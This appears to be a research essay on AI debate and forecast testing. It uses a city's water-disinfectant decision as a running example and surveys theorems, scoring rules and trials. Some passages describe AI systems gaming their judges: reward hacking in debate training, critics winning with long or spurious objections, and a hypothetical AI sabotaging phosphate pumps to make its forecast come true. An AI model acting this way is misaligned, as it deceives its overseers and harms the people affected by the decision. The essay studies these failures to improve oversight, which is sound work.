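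The proof uses a game between the forecaster, who wins if she passes the test, and an opponent called Nature, who picks the sequence of outcomes. If Nature had to announce its strategy first, possibly a random one, the forecaster would know the true probabilities. She could state them and pass with probability 1 − ε, because the test rarely fails a forecaster who does so. By the minimax theorem, it makes no difference who commits first in a zero-sum game of this type. The forecaster therefore has a random strategy that does equally well without knowing Nature's strategy.

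Olszewski and Sandroni extended the result to tests with no time limit. Their theorem covers every future-independent test, meaning one that depends only on the outcomes so far and the forecasts the forecaster actually made. If a forecaster who knows the true probabilities passes such a test with probability 1 − ε, an ignorant forecaster can pass it with probability 1 − ε − δ, for any δ above zero. For example, if the informed forecaster fails at most 5% of the time, an ignorant one can pass more than 94% of the time, however long a record the judge collects.

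### Ways to catch a lone forecaster

The theorem implies that if forecasters knew the test in advance, a record of passing it cannot rule out that they are ignorant. Olszewski and Sandroni show that no ignorant strategy can pass all future-independent tests at once, so a judge could benefit from keeping the test secret. Secrecy is hard to maintain in training, where the debaters would gradually learn the test from their rewards.

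The judge could also require a forecaster to state at the outset what she would predict after every possible run of outcomes. An ignorant forecaster cannot pass some tests of these predictions, and *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs one that also rarely rejects the truth. For 24 monthly readings of "low" or "high", the forecaster would have to state nearly 17 million probabilities. Human experts never provide this, but the developer of an AI system can save the system and ask it about outcomes that didn't happen. However, *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2006) calls the known tests of this type computationally infeasible, and some have no limit on the number of steps they may take. *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2006) adds that an ignorant forecaster can keep up a false reputation under any test that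 does not reject the truth, for any number of periods fixed in advance.

Another way is to accept that the test will sometimes fail an informed forecaster. For example, a judge who fails anyone with a Brier score above 0.10 will catch most ignorant forecasters, but he will also fail a perfect forecaster of coin tosses. In a separate paper, the economist Colin Stewart shows that effective testing is generally possible if the judge has prior beliefs about the process and accepts what those beliefs imply is a small probability of failing a true expert. The council has some beliefs of this kind about water chemistry, but the guarantee depends on how accurate they are.

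Fortnow and Vohra look instead at how much computing the ignorant strategy requires. In their test, a sequence of yes-or-no outcomes encodes a large number and then its prime factors. A forecaster fails only if the factors are correct and she gave them a probability below ε once the number was known. An informed forecaster fails with probability below ε, because she fails only when an outcome she correctly gave a probability below ε occurs. An ignorant forecaster who passes on every sequence must give the correct factors of every number a probability of at least ε. Anyone could then factor a number by sampling from her forecasts a few times, but nobody knows how to factor large numbers efficiently on an ordinary computer.

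A second test in the same paper uses the interactive proofs behind IP = PSPACE. The outcomes encode a conversation between a prover and a judge, and a forecaster who can pass without knowing what process generates the outcomes must be able to solve the hardest problems in PSPACE. Both tests are fast, so a judge with little computing power can run them on a forecaster with much more.

These tests catch an ignorant forecaster only if the outcomes encode a hard problem and its answer. Lead readings don't, so nearly everyone who forecast them would pass the factoring test. The results show that no feasible strategy lets an ignorant forecaster pass every test on every sequence. They leave open whether she could pass a sensible test on a utility's records.

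### Two forecasters against each other

The results are different when a test compares two forecasters. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) describes such a test, assuming that one of the two knows the true probabilities. The test starts with even odds on which one that is. After each outcome, it multiplies each forecaster's odds by the probability they gave to that outcome.

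Suppose Alice and Bob had forecast the result for each of the 40 utilities before it switched to chloramine. Alice said each time that lead had an 80% chance of staying low, and Bob said 60%. Each success multiplies the odds in Alice's favour by 80/60, or 4/3, and each failure halves them. With 32 successes and 8 failures, the odds that she is the informed one are about 39 to 1.

If Alice is informed, Bob can do little about this. Whatever he forecasts, the ratio of his odds to hers averages exactly 1 after every outcome, so the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. He can avoid falling behind quickly only by giving nearly the same forecasts as she does. If he says 78% each time, it takes about 2,500 outcomes on average for the odds to reach 20 to 1 in Alice's favor, compared with about 33 if he says 60%. But if his forecasts are that close to the truth, the council has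 little reason to care which of them it listens to.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain why the trick in Sandroni's proof fails here. With a lone forecaster, a Nature that picks the true process at random is equivalent to one that uses a single averaged process. If one of the forecasters knows which process Nature picked, the two are no longer equivalent, because that forecaster's statements reveal the difference.

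*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) uses a different test, called cross-calibration. It divides the scale from 0% to 100% into equal intervals, and in each period all forecasters name an interval at the same time. The judge checks each combination of forecasts separately. For instance, he takes the months in which Alice said 80–90% and Bob said 60–70%, and works out how often lead was low. That frequency can't lie in both intervals, so if the combination keeps coming up, at least one forecaster fails. Two forecasters can both pass only if their intervals are the same or adjacent in all but a finite number of periods.

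The table gives the assumptions and conclusions of these theorems. Being informed means knowing, at every step, the true probability of the next outcome given everything so far.

| Test | What it assumes | What it concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Al-Najjar and Weinstein's comparison | Two forecasters, one of them informed | In a fixed finite time, the test picks the informed one with any desired reliability, unless the other was close to the truth in all but a fixed number of periods |
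| Cross-calibration | At least one informed forecaster and an endless sequence | The informed forecaster passes with probability 1, whatever the others do. Any given uninformed strategy fails with probability 1, except on a "category one" set of true processes |
| Strict cross-calibration, with no overlap between intervals | Two or more forecasters, none informed, who cannot coordinate their random choices | All but at most one fail with probability 1, except on a category one set of true processes |

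A category one set is small in the sense that it is a countable union of nowhere dense sets. A set of processes is nowhere dense if every open region in the space of processes contains a smaller open region with no members of the set. Feinberg and Stewart chose this sense of small because the collection of all processes has no natural uniform measure. A category one set doesn't necessarily have a low probability, so their theorem doesn't show that the city's process is unlikely to be one of the exceptions.

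The last row of the table is the only result that applies when nobody is informed, but its strict test can fail an informed forecaster, for example when the true probabilities approach a boundary between two intervals without reaching it. The test also does not identify a forecaster worth trusting, since the one who survives may know as little as the rest.

Feinberg and Stewart note that if the forecasters could coordinate their random choices, they "could act as one" and pass the test together. This matters for AI debate because developers may well train both debaters from the same AI model, and two copies of one model may tend to make the same forecasts without communicating. The judge would then learn nothing from their agreement.

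### How near this comes to a debate theorem

Of the results so far, the comparative tests come closest to a debate theorem for a world that nobody can simulate. The judge does not need to understand the world or check any argument. An informed debater wins or passes no matter what the rival does, which is like completeness, and an ignorant one loses in most worlds, which is like soundness. The outcomes needn't be independent, and the judge doesn't have to be able to repeat anything, whereas Theorem 6.2 of Brown-Cohen and colleagues requires that he can. A single sequence of outcomes might contain other cities' switches, monthly readings from this city, and results from the pipe rigs.

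But the verdict on the forecasters doesn't settle any particular forecast, least of all the next one. Under Al-Najjar and Weinstein's theorem, the losing forecaster can be close to the truth in all but a fixed number of periods. Similarly, a forecaster with an excellent record may be badly wrong in a few cases, and the switch the council is considering could be one of them. That is more likely if the switch differs from everything else in the sequence, for instance because the city has an unusual kind of scale.

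The theorems also require many outcomes, but the council's question will produce only one, in two years. If lead stays low after the switch, the odds favoring Alice's 80% forecast over Bob's 60% move only from even to 4 to 3. To get stronger evidence about whose forecasts to trust, the council has to start collecting forecasts years before it needs them, on questions that are answered sooner.

The third gap is the assumption that somebody is informed. If neither debater knows the true probabilities, Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test still selects one of them. Feinberg and Stewart point out that it cannot stop false experts from manipulating it jointly. For a new disinfectant in an old network, nobody may know the true probabilities to within ten percentage points. A test that compares two forecasters can then find the better one, who may still be a poor forecaster.

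### When the forecast decides what happens

So far, the judge has watched outcomes that would have happened anyway. The council wants forecasts to help it choose between options, but it will see the result of only the option it chooses.

A result counts as good if by-products stay within the limits and lead does not rise. Suppose Alice believes that switching to chloramine with phosphate has a 60% chance of a good result, and that keeping chlorine has a 5% chance because by-products will almost certainly exceed the limits. The council takes the option with the higher forecast, waits two years, and gives Alice a Brier penalty for her forecast about that option.

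If she is honest, the council switches, and she expects a penalty of 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. If she says that switching has no chance of success, the council keeps chlorine, and she expects a penalty of 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05. She isn't penalized for lying about switching, because nobody sees what would have happened. She therefore expects a better Brier score if she steers the city towards an outcome that is easy to predict, which in this case is a failure.

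The economists and computer scientists who study this problem describe the council's method of choosing as a decision rule. In a model by Yiling Chen and Ian Kash, which *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) describes, the forecaster reports a table *P* of the probability of each outcome *o* under each option *i*. The decision rule picks option *i* with probability *D_i*(*P*), and the forecaster then receives a score *S_i,o*(*P*) that depends on the option, the outcome and her report. The scoring rule is proper for that decision rule if, for every true table *P* and every other report *Q*:

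Σ *D_i*(*P*) × *P_i,o* × *S_i,o*(*P*) ≥ Σ *D_i*(*Q*) × *P_i,o* × *S_i,o*(*Q*)

Both sums run over all options and outcomes. The rule is strictly proper if the left side is always larger. Alice's report appears twice on each side, in her score and in the choice of option. Ordinary scoring rules don't account for the choice.

As *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) summarises Chen and Kash's condition, strict properness requires a decision rule with full support, which means that every option must have some chance of being taken, whatever the forecaster reports. The council can then remove the incentive to steer by dividing the penalty for the option it takes by the probability of taking that option. Suppose it takes the option with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. These probabilities cancel out in Alice's average penalty, which becomes the sum of her ordinary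 penalties for both options. That sum is 0.24 + 0.05 = 0.29 if she is honest, and 0.60 + 0.05 = 0.65 if she says that switching can't succeed.

The council must actually take the worse option one time in ten, which by Alice's figures lowers the city's chance of a good result from 60% to 54.5%. Few councils would let a random draw decide what residents drink, particularly when a mistake cannot be undone. Lowering the 10% makes the scores erratic, because the penalty on an option with a 1-in-1,000 chance of being chosen is multiplied by 1,000. A forecaster who dislikes risk might then distort her statements, and training on such scores would need an enormous number of decisions.

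Some honesty is still possible when the council doesn't choose at random. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that no symmetric scoring rule, meaning one that treats good and bad outcomes alike, makes honesty the best strategy when a council always takes the option with the best forecast. An asymmetric rule can do better. For example, the council could pay Alice 2*q* − *q*² if the result is good and charge her *q*² if it is bad, where *q* is the chance she stated for the option it took. She still does best by stating her true belief *p* about that option, which gives her an expected payment of *p*². That is 0.36 for switching and 0.0025 for chlorine, so she also wants the council to take the better option. But she can state any chance below 60% for chlorine without being found out. The council reliably learns which option she thinks is better and how good she thinks it is, but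 not how much worse she thinks the other one is.

Another solution is to score predictions of something the council sees for both options before it decides. *Beyond Self-Resolution* lists such proxy outcomes among the known remedies. The city's engineers can run chlorine and chloramine through old pipes in side-by-side test rigs, and an ordinary Brier score then gives Alice an incentive to predict both results honestly. The council still has to work out what the rig results imply for the city's taps.

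**Forecasters with a stake.** All of these rules assume that Alice cares only about her score. If her developer also sells dosing equipment for chloramine, she may want the city to switch whatever she believes. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) designs scoring rules that offset what the expert gains from the decision, so that her total reward is still a proper score. To use them, the council has to know the size of that gain. It can easily find out the size of a sales commission, but would struggle to measure a preference that an AI system picked up in training. The paper also assumes that the decision maker sees the forecast quantity whatever it decides. This holds for next summer's water temperature, but if the city doesn't switch, the council can't observe what lead levels would have been after switching.

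*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) comes closest to debate. It scores several forecasters against one another so that their scores add up to a constant, and pairs this with a decision rule called optimistic-max, under which the council takes the option with the most favourable forecast anyone has given. Suppose Alice and Bob both believe the figures above, and each one's score is the other's Brier penalty minus their own. If both say that switching can't succeed, the council keeps chlorine and neither gains. Bob can do better by saying 60%. The council then switches, and he expects a penalty of 0.24 against Alice's 0.60, which puts him 0.36 ahead. Forecasters no longer gain by steering the council towards a predictable failure, because that lowers both penalties equally.

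The paper shows that in every equilibrium, the council takes the option it would have taken if it had relied on any one forecaster alone. The guarantee doesn't cover debaters who are still learning. If Alice recklessly claims that chlorine has a 95% chance, the council keeps chlorine, and the city is worse off even though Alice loses heavily to Bob. And if the debaters have different information, a council that always listens to the most optimistic forecast will tend to act on the most overoptimistic one.

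### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can also change the outcome of an option that has already been chosen. Suppose the city has decided to switch, and the utility will add phosphate only if Alice puts the risk of a rise in lead above 30%. The risk is 5% with phosphate and 60% without it. No forecast she publishes can be correct, because any number above 30% leads to a risk of 5% and any other number leads to a risk of 60%. Under the Brier score, she does best by saying just over 30%, even though she knows the risk will then be 5%.

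In other cases, several forecasts can be correct. Suppose the city will cancel funding for pipe maintenance if Alice says the switch will probably fail. She could forecast a 90% chance of failure, which would be correct because maintenance stopped, or a 10% chance, which would be correct because it continued. *Beyond Self-Resolution* lists another remedy, performative fixed points, which are forecasts that remain correct after people react to them. But here both forecasts are fixed points with an expected Brier penalty of 0.09, so the score gives Alice no reason to choose the one that is better for the city.

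The council can avoid both cases by asking for separate forecasts with and without phosphate, or with and without maintenance. The utility's reaction then becomes one of the options, and the rules for scoring decisions apply. But the council has to think of the reactions in advance, and residents may react too, for example by buying filters or running their taps before they drink.

The comparative tests assume that predictions don't affect outcomes. In Feinberg and Stewart's model, the probability of the next outcome may depend on all the earlier outcomes, but not on what anyone predicted. Two debaters whose predictions guide the utility would violate this assumption every month.

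A debater who can affect the outcome as well as predict it has even more ways to cheat. Suppose the AI system behind Alice also controls the phosphate pumps. If a good result has a 60% chance, an honest forecast gives her an average penalty of 0.24. If she instead predicts certain failure and then turns the pumps off, her penalty is zero. Scoring her against Bob makes this worse, because he doesn't know about the pumps and will lose to her. The asymmetric payment removes the reward for sabotage, since a bad result never earns her anything. But it rewards her for any good result, even one she gets by influencing which homes the utility samples.

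All of these scoring rules give a correct prediction the same score whether the forecaster foresaw the outcome or caused it. The council therefore has to prevent both debaters from influencing the pumps, the chemical orders or the choice of homes, and have people who haven't seen the forecasts take the samples.

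## Look at what trials have shown

The council won't know its own outcome for two years, but researchers have already run many debates on questions whose answers they knew. These trials can test three assumptions of the theorems: the judge answers the final query correctly, the honest side has the advantage, and true claims have sturdy arguments. Most trials test the first two together, because they record only whether the judge's verdict was right. A wrong verdict can mean that the judge misjudged a claim he could have checked, or that the honest debater never led him to it.

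Trials usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues to the judge for one answer, with no opponent. In many trials, the experimenters make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time.

### Debates over texts the judge cannot read

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported on debates between people in which dishonest debaters found they could avoid losing by using obfuscated arguments, which contain an error that neither side can locate. This counted against the assumption that the honest side has the advantage. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think the result suggests that debaters may drift towards such arguments in some settings. Later trials have barely tested whether this happens, because their debates are too short for an argument to branch into hundreds of sub-claims. None of the trials below measured ρ, so they don't show how often true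 claims have sturdy arguments.

Researchers next tested debate on reading comprehension. In 2022 trials, debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer hard questions about a long text. In 2023, debaters who could read the text argued before judges who could not, and debate did better than consultancy. According to Zhang and colleagues, judges made many of their errors under consultancy because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

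Akbir Khan and colleagues repeated the hidden-text design in 2024 with language models as debaters. Non-expert human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% for people who answered without the text or a debate. Judges also did better when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer without one.

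The difference matters for the council. In a hidden-text debate, a debater can win by quoting the passage, much as the "no" side could win a dispute about 14 Mill Street by producing the inventory. The results support using debate to find facts in records too long for the judge to read. They provide less evidence about disputes where everyone has read the same file.

### When a critic helps a judge who sees everything

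Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps if no text is hidden. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with computer-checkable answers. One AI system proposed an answer and argued for it, a second, the critic, said whether it agreed, and a weaker one judged whether the answer was right. Under consultancy, the judge heard only the proposer, which could argue for its own answer.

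The judges' scores are macro-F1, which averages how well a judge recognises right answers and how well it recognises wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The table also gives the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it worked through the problem itself instead of repeating what it was told.

| Debater and judge | Task | Score with debate, compared with consultancy | Correct verdicts the judge had checked: consultancy | The same: debate |
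|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (could be chance) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (could be chance) | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped the first three pairs, mainly because the judges approved fewer wrong answers. In those pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the last two pairs, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge checked less on its own when it had a critic. Elasky and colleagues call this pattern a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs. The size of the gain also depends on the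 judge's instructions, since a simpler prompt cut the first pair's gain to 7.3 points.

The judges that benefited ended within three points of their critic's score. A good critic can therefore bring a judge up to about its own level, but there is little sign that the two together do better than the critic alone. If Bob misunderstands the scale in the city's pipes, the judge will probably make the same mistake.

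Further argument after the critic's opening statement made almost no difference. Judges who read the whole debate and judges who read only the opening statements gave the same verdict 94–99% of the time. In the theorems, the judge often has less to check because many rounds narrow a dispute to one checkable claim. These debates didn't narrow disputes this way, so they test a single expert objection more than they test the protocols with proofs.

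Elasky and colleagues chose code and logic because they could compare every verdict with a correct answer. They hope critics could also expose a hidden causal assumption in a scientific proposal, but say their experiments don't test this. A critic can clearly outdo the judge at code by finding an input that makes the program fail. For a forecast about lead, someone would first have to show that the critic forecasts better than the judge.

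### Judges who already have opinions

Human judges usually start with a view. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged 121 factual claims over 448 debates and 448 consultancies, with GPT-4o arguing in both. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after the debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after the consultancies.

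Debate helped mostly by keeping judges from abandoning correct answers. Judges who began with the right answer kept it only 49.3% of the time when a consultant argued for the wrong one. Judges with mainstream views abandoned a correct answer in 22.9% of consultancies, compared with 8.6% of debates. For sceptical judges, debate finished 4.7 points ahead of consultancy, a gap that could be due to chance.

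Debate also made judges' stated confidence more accurate than consultancy did, but only slightly better than always saying 50%. The Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%.

Some of the COVID-19 claims resemble the council's, for example that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. But experts made the answer key by comparing each claim with published research, and the debaters could cite that research. The trial therefore measures how well judges find out what the literature supports. None of the claims was about what would happen if a particular city required masks. Rahman and colleagues also tried climate claims, but only with AI judges.

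*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes a larger trial, with 507 people spread over five conditions. People who read a debate rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while those who questioned a consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started ten points lower, so its 16-point gain somewhat overstates the benefit of debate. It finished about nine points ahead, a difference that could easily be due to chance with roughly a hundred people in each condition.

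In another condition, people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. This is close to what the council needs, because a debate about pipe scale is useful only if it improves the council's view of the taps. Accuracy rose from 50.6% before the debate to 58.4% after, but the rise was not statistically significant. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, since people who answered the debated question finished with almost the same accuracy. But the uncertainty range for that comparison runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so the benefit may also be much smaller when the question changes.

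Some groups of judges did better than single judges. When the researchers combined people's answers by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and weighting the votes by confidence gave 65.3%. Letting the judges talk to one another after the debate did not help. Confidence was also a useful sign of accuracy, since in the pooled data, judges who rated theirs at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time. A council that uses debate could reasonably have several people judge separately and treat hesitant verdicts as weak.

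AI judges gave mixed results, which matters because developers often use a model instead of a person as the judge in training. Some were told to hold a true or false general belief about the topic before judging a specific claim. Debate pushed Claude Sonnet 4 further towards its assigned belief. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with a true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with a false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro with a false belief improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. Without an assigned belief, GPT-5.2 gained five or six percentage points from debate and Claude Sonnet 4 lost about six, though the loss could be chance.

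In panels of seven AI judges that were all copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time but corrected a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Asking more copies of the same judge is therefore a poor way to make a final query more reliable.

In all these trials, the debaters were asked to make their case with evidence and reasons. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examines whether adding rhetorical tricks gives one side an advantage with human judges when the right answer is known.

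### Debaters that train against the judge

The theorems describe debaters who play well, but the COVID-19 trial and the 507-person trial used ready-made models instructed to argue. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model by debate and examined what it learned. This is the most direct test so far of whether the honest side keeps its advantage as both debaters improve.

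The model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, learned to solve competition mathematics problems. It wrote solutions as Alice and criticised them as Bob. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers left unchanged. Alice's reward was the share of the judge's eight verdicts in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. For comparison, the researchers trained another copy with the same judge but no Bob.

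Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, because she learned to write wrong solutions that the judge would accept. With Bob, the judge's verdicts matched the truth closely for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. Training directly on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the two-point gain in peak accuracy. Developers who lack the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that doesn't get worse if they train too long.

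An even weaker judge was easier to fool, but letting Alice reply to Bob's criticism made up for it. In another experiment, training by debate made the model more accurate even though the researchers had instructed it to misbehave.

However, debate worked only after the researchers limited the length of Bob's criticisms. In early runs without a limit, Bob's objections grew longer and he soon won almost every debate, whether or not Alice was right, because the judge favoured length. In the theorems' terms, this is a failure of completeness, since a debater with a correct answer could not reliably win. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. They cite a separate 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

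Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but also kept Bob from making a more detailed case. He can point out a wrong step in a mathematical solution within that limit, but may not be able to explain why warm water in a dead-end main changes what phosphate does. A judge who already favours long answers can't be trusted with the longer explanation. The limits also came from trial and error on problems with known answers. A developer who trained debaters on forecasts would have no quick way to see that Bob had started to win dishonestly.

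### Forecasts that later came true or didn't

A few experiments have had AI systems discuss forecasts of real events, then scored the forecasts against what happened. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) used 375 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. Three copies of a model read the same documents, gave probabilities with reasons, then read one another's answers and revised their own. The group scored 0.202 on the Brier scale, and one copy answering alone with no special instructions scored 0.201. The group was on the right side of 50% more often (73.9% against 66.7%), but its probabilities were no better overall.

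The researchers then gave each copy some documents that the others couldn't see. The Brier score improved to 0.178, and accuracy rose to 77.9%. The same system scored 0.193 when every copy could see all the documents. When the copies exchanged probabilities without reasons, the score was 0.211, worse than one copy alone. A third round of discussion also made the forecasts worse.

These figures fit Kovařík and Carey's favourable case, in which each argument adds independent evidence about an unknown fact. For the council, the figures suggest giving the two debaters different sources, such as maintenance records for one and other cities' monitoring data for the other, and having both explain their reasoning.

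*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, by Schneider and Schramm (2025), gives weaker evidence in the same direction. Groups of three models forecast 202 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, then read one another's reasoning and revised their forecasts. The study tested four set-ups, with identical or different models and with shared or divided information. Only groups of different models with shared information improved significantly. Their average log loss, a penalty based on the probability given to the actual outcome, fell from 0.501 to 0.481. That is about the same as giving the actual outcome a 61.8% chance instead of 60.6%. The researchers did not adjust for running four tests, and the result (*p* = 0.017) would not be significant at the stricter threshold of 0.0125 that a simple adjustment requires.

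Groups of identical models did slightly worse after discussion, though the change could be due to chance. Schneider and Schramm found no clear benefit from extra information, whereas Li, Tao and colleagues did. Schneider and Schramm suspect that their own summaries of the information were of little use.

Neither experiment is a debate as the theorems define it, because nobody had to defend a false answer and no judge chose a winner. The results therefore don't show whether an honest forecaster beats a dishonest one. The experiments also don't test the consequences of an action, because the models forecast events they could not influence and nobody had to choose between options.

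### People who argued for months

The longest arguments about consequences have been between people. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people spent several months forecasting possible catastrophes and trying to persuade one another. About half were experts, and the rest were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The two groups' views hardly converged. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

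The institute then published an adversarial collaboration in 2024, in which 22 people who disagreed about AI worked together to find the source of their disagreement. The median forecast of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% in the sceptical one. Neither group moved much towards the other. The participants also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The answer to one of the best questions was expected to close the gap by only about one percentage point.

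These arguments show how hard it can be for opponents to agree on an aggregation rule. The participants could agree on a near-term fact and still disagree about what it implied for 2100. Engineers arguing about lead are in a better position, because they share much more knowledge of chemistry and will have an answer in two years. No judge decided the participants' arguments, so we can't tell whom a judge would have believed.

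Some of the tournament's early questions have since been settled. For example, an AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. Under Al-Najjar and Weinstein's comparison, which assumes that one of the two groups is informed, this result alone would multiply the odds in the experts' favour by about 3.7. But both groups had thought it unlikely, and a better forecast about mathematics is only weak evidence that the experts' forecasts about extinction are better too.

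### The missing trial

No published trial appears to have had an honest and a dishonest debater argue about an action's consequences, let a judge decide, and then checked the verdict by taking the action. The trials with judges used questions that somebody had already answered, and those with real outcomes involved no judge or action.

Researchers could run such a trial with experiments that are under way. For example, before a laboratory finishes testing old pipes with chlorine and chloramine, two AI systems could argue about which pipes will release more lead. The laboratory would assign a disinfectant to each pipe at random. The debaters could not have read the answers during training, because nobody would know them yet. Some questions should be ones where the accepted explanation turns out to be incomplete, as it was in Washington, because otherwise a judge who knows the textbook would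 do well without a debate.

If judges are right 60% of the time with a consultant and 70% with a debate, roughly the difference in the COVID-19 trial, researchers would need about 360 independent verdicts under each method for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Laboratories could run that many pipe tests, but tests that share a batch of water or a source of pipes would not be fully independent, so researchers would need more of them.

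## Decide what a debated answer may be used for

Even a method that did well in such a trial would sometimes give wrong answers. Before the council acts on a verdict, it needs to know how often debate is wrong on questions like its own and how serious the consequences of a mistake would be.

### Most questions or every question

Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 protocol in which Bob states probabilities and Alice looks for errors in them, has a guarantee about Alice's average accuracy over the collection of questions that the developer draws from. Theorem 6.2 of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2025 paper, which is separate from the 2023 theorem about chance, shows that Alice answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly once training has settled. The developer chooses ε, which is a small number. If ε is 0.2%, Alice gets more than 99% right, so she makes fewer than 100 mistakes in 10,000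 questions on average.

The theorem's two main conditions are that Alice can answer every sub-claim and that her arguments are sturdy. Each condition can fail on at most a share ε/ρ^(*d*+1) of the questions. If ε is 0.002, ρ is 4 and *d* is 5, this share is 0.002/4,096, or about one question in two million.

The allowance is so small because an honest Alice gains only 1/4,096 of a point per debate but can lose about a whole point on a question where her argument is fragile. One such question in every 4,096 could cancel everything she gains by being honest.

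The council's question does not meet the first condition, because neither debater can answer the sub-claim about the next two summers. The allowance permits about one such forecast in a collection of two million questions. Checking directly that a collection stays within the allowance is also impractical. To be 95% sure that failures are rarer than one in two million, a developer would have to examine about six million questions and find no failures.

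Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest looking at Alice's average reward instead, which drops below a known level if the conditions fail. But a high average is reassuring only if Bob is playing nearly as well as he can, because a Bob who misses errors lets a dishonest Alice earn more.

The 2026 protocol of Li and colleagues has a guarantee for each question. In the same example, each run has at least a 1/1,024 chance of catching a false answer, however well Alice does on other questions. An honest Alice with a sturdy argument never loses, so a single loss is enough to reject her answer. A false answer has at most about a 1-in-1,000 chance of surviving 7,070 runs. If each run takes a reviewer an hour, that many runs would take one person about three and a half years of full-time work.

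This calculation assumes that reviewers always give the same answer to the same query. If one answer in a hundred surprised even an honest Alice, she would lose about 70 of the 7,070 runs. A liar might lose only about seven more, a difference that chance could easily hide. The council would gain little from the stronger guarantee unless its reviewers were extremely consistent.

### Does Bob have to know his opponent?

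The two protocols also differ in what an honest Bob needs to know about Alice. In prover-estimator debate, the proof fixes Alice's strategy and then constructs a Bob who does well against it. The result is called a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player, the leader, commits to the strategy that does best given the other player's best reply.

Bob learns to correct for one of Alice's habits, such as exaggerating claims about phosphate. If further training gives her a different habit, those corrections no longer help and he has to learn new ones, so he needs several updates for each of hers.

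In the 2026 protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the opponent does. Bob's choice of sub-claim doesn't depend on Alice's habits, so a developer could replace her with a newer model without retraining him. Li and colleagues therefore expect training to be more stable.

### What a 1% error rate is worth

A developer who uses debate to check 10,000 software changes can tolerate 100 mistakes if tests catch most of them later and engineers can undo the changes. The council is making one change, and if that change is a mistake, it can't undo residents' exposure to lead.

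Suppose a failed switch would do 100 times as much harm as a successful one would do good. The council should then switch only if the chance of failure is below 1 in 101, or just under 1%. Even if the theorem's error rate applied to this question, the council would be at about the break-even point. If a failure would do only twice as much harm as a success would do good, the council could accept up to a one in three chance of failure.

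An average error rate doesn't show which questions get wrong answers. If 80 of the 10,000 questions were about changing the disinfectant in cities with lead pipes, Alice could get all 80 wrong and still be within the limit. A council that asked only such questions would then always get a wrong answer.

The average error rate carries over to other collections of questions only if they resemble the original. If no kind of question comes up more than ten times as often in use as in training, the error rate stays below 10%. If some kinds come up a hundred times as often, the theorem puts no limit on the error rate.

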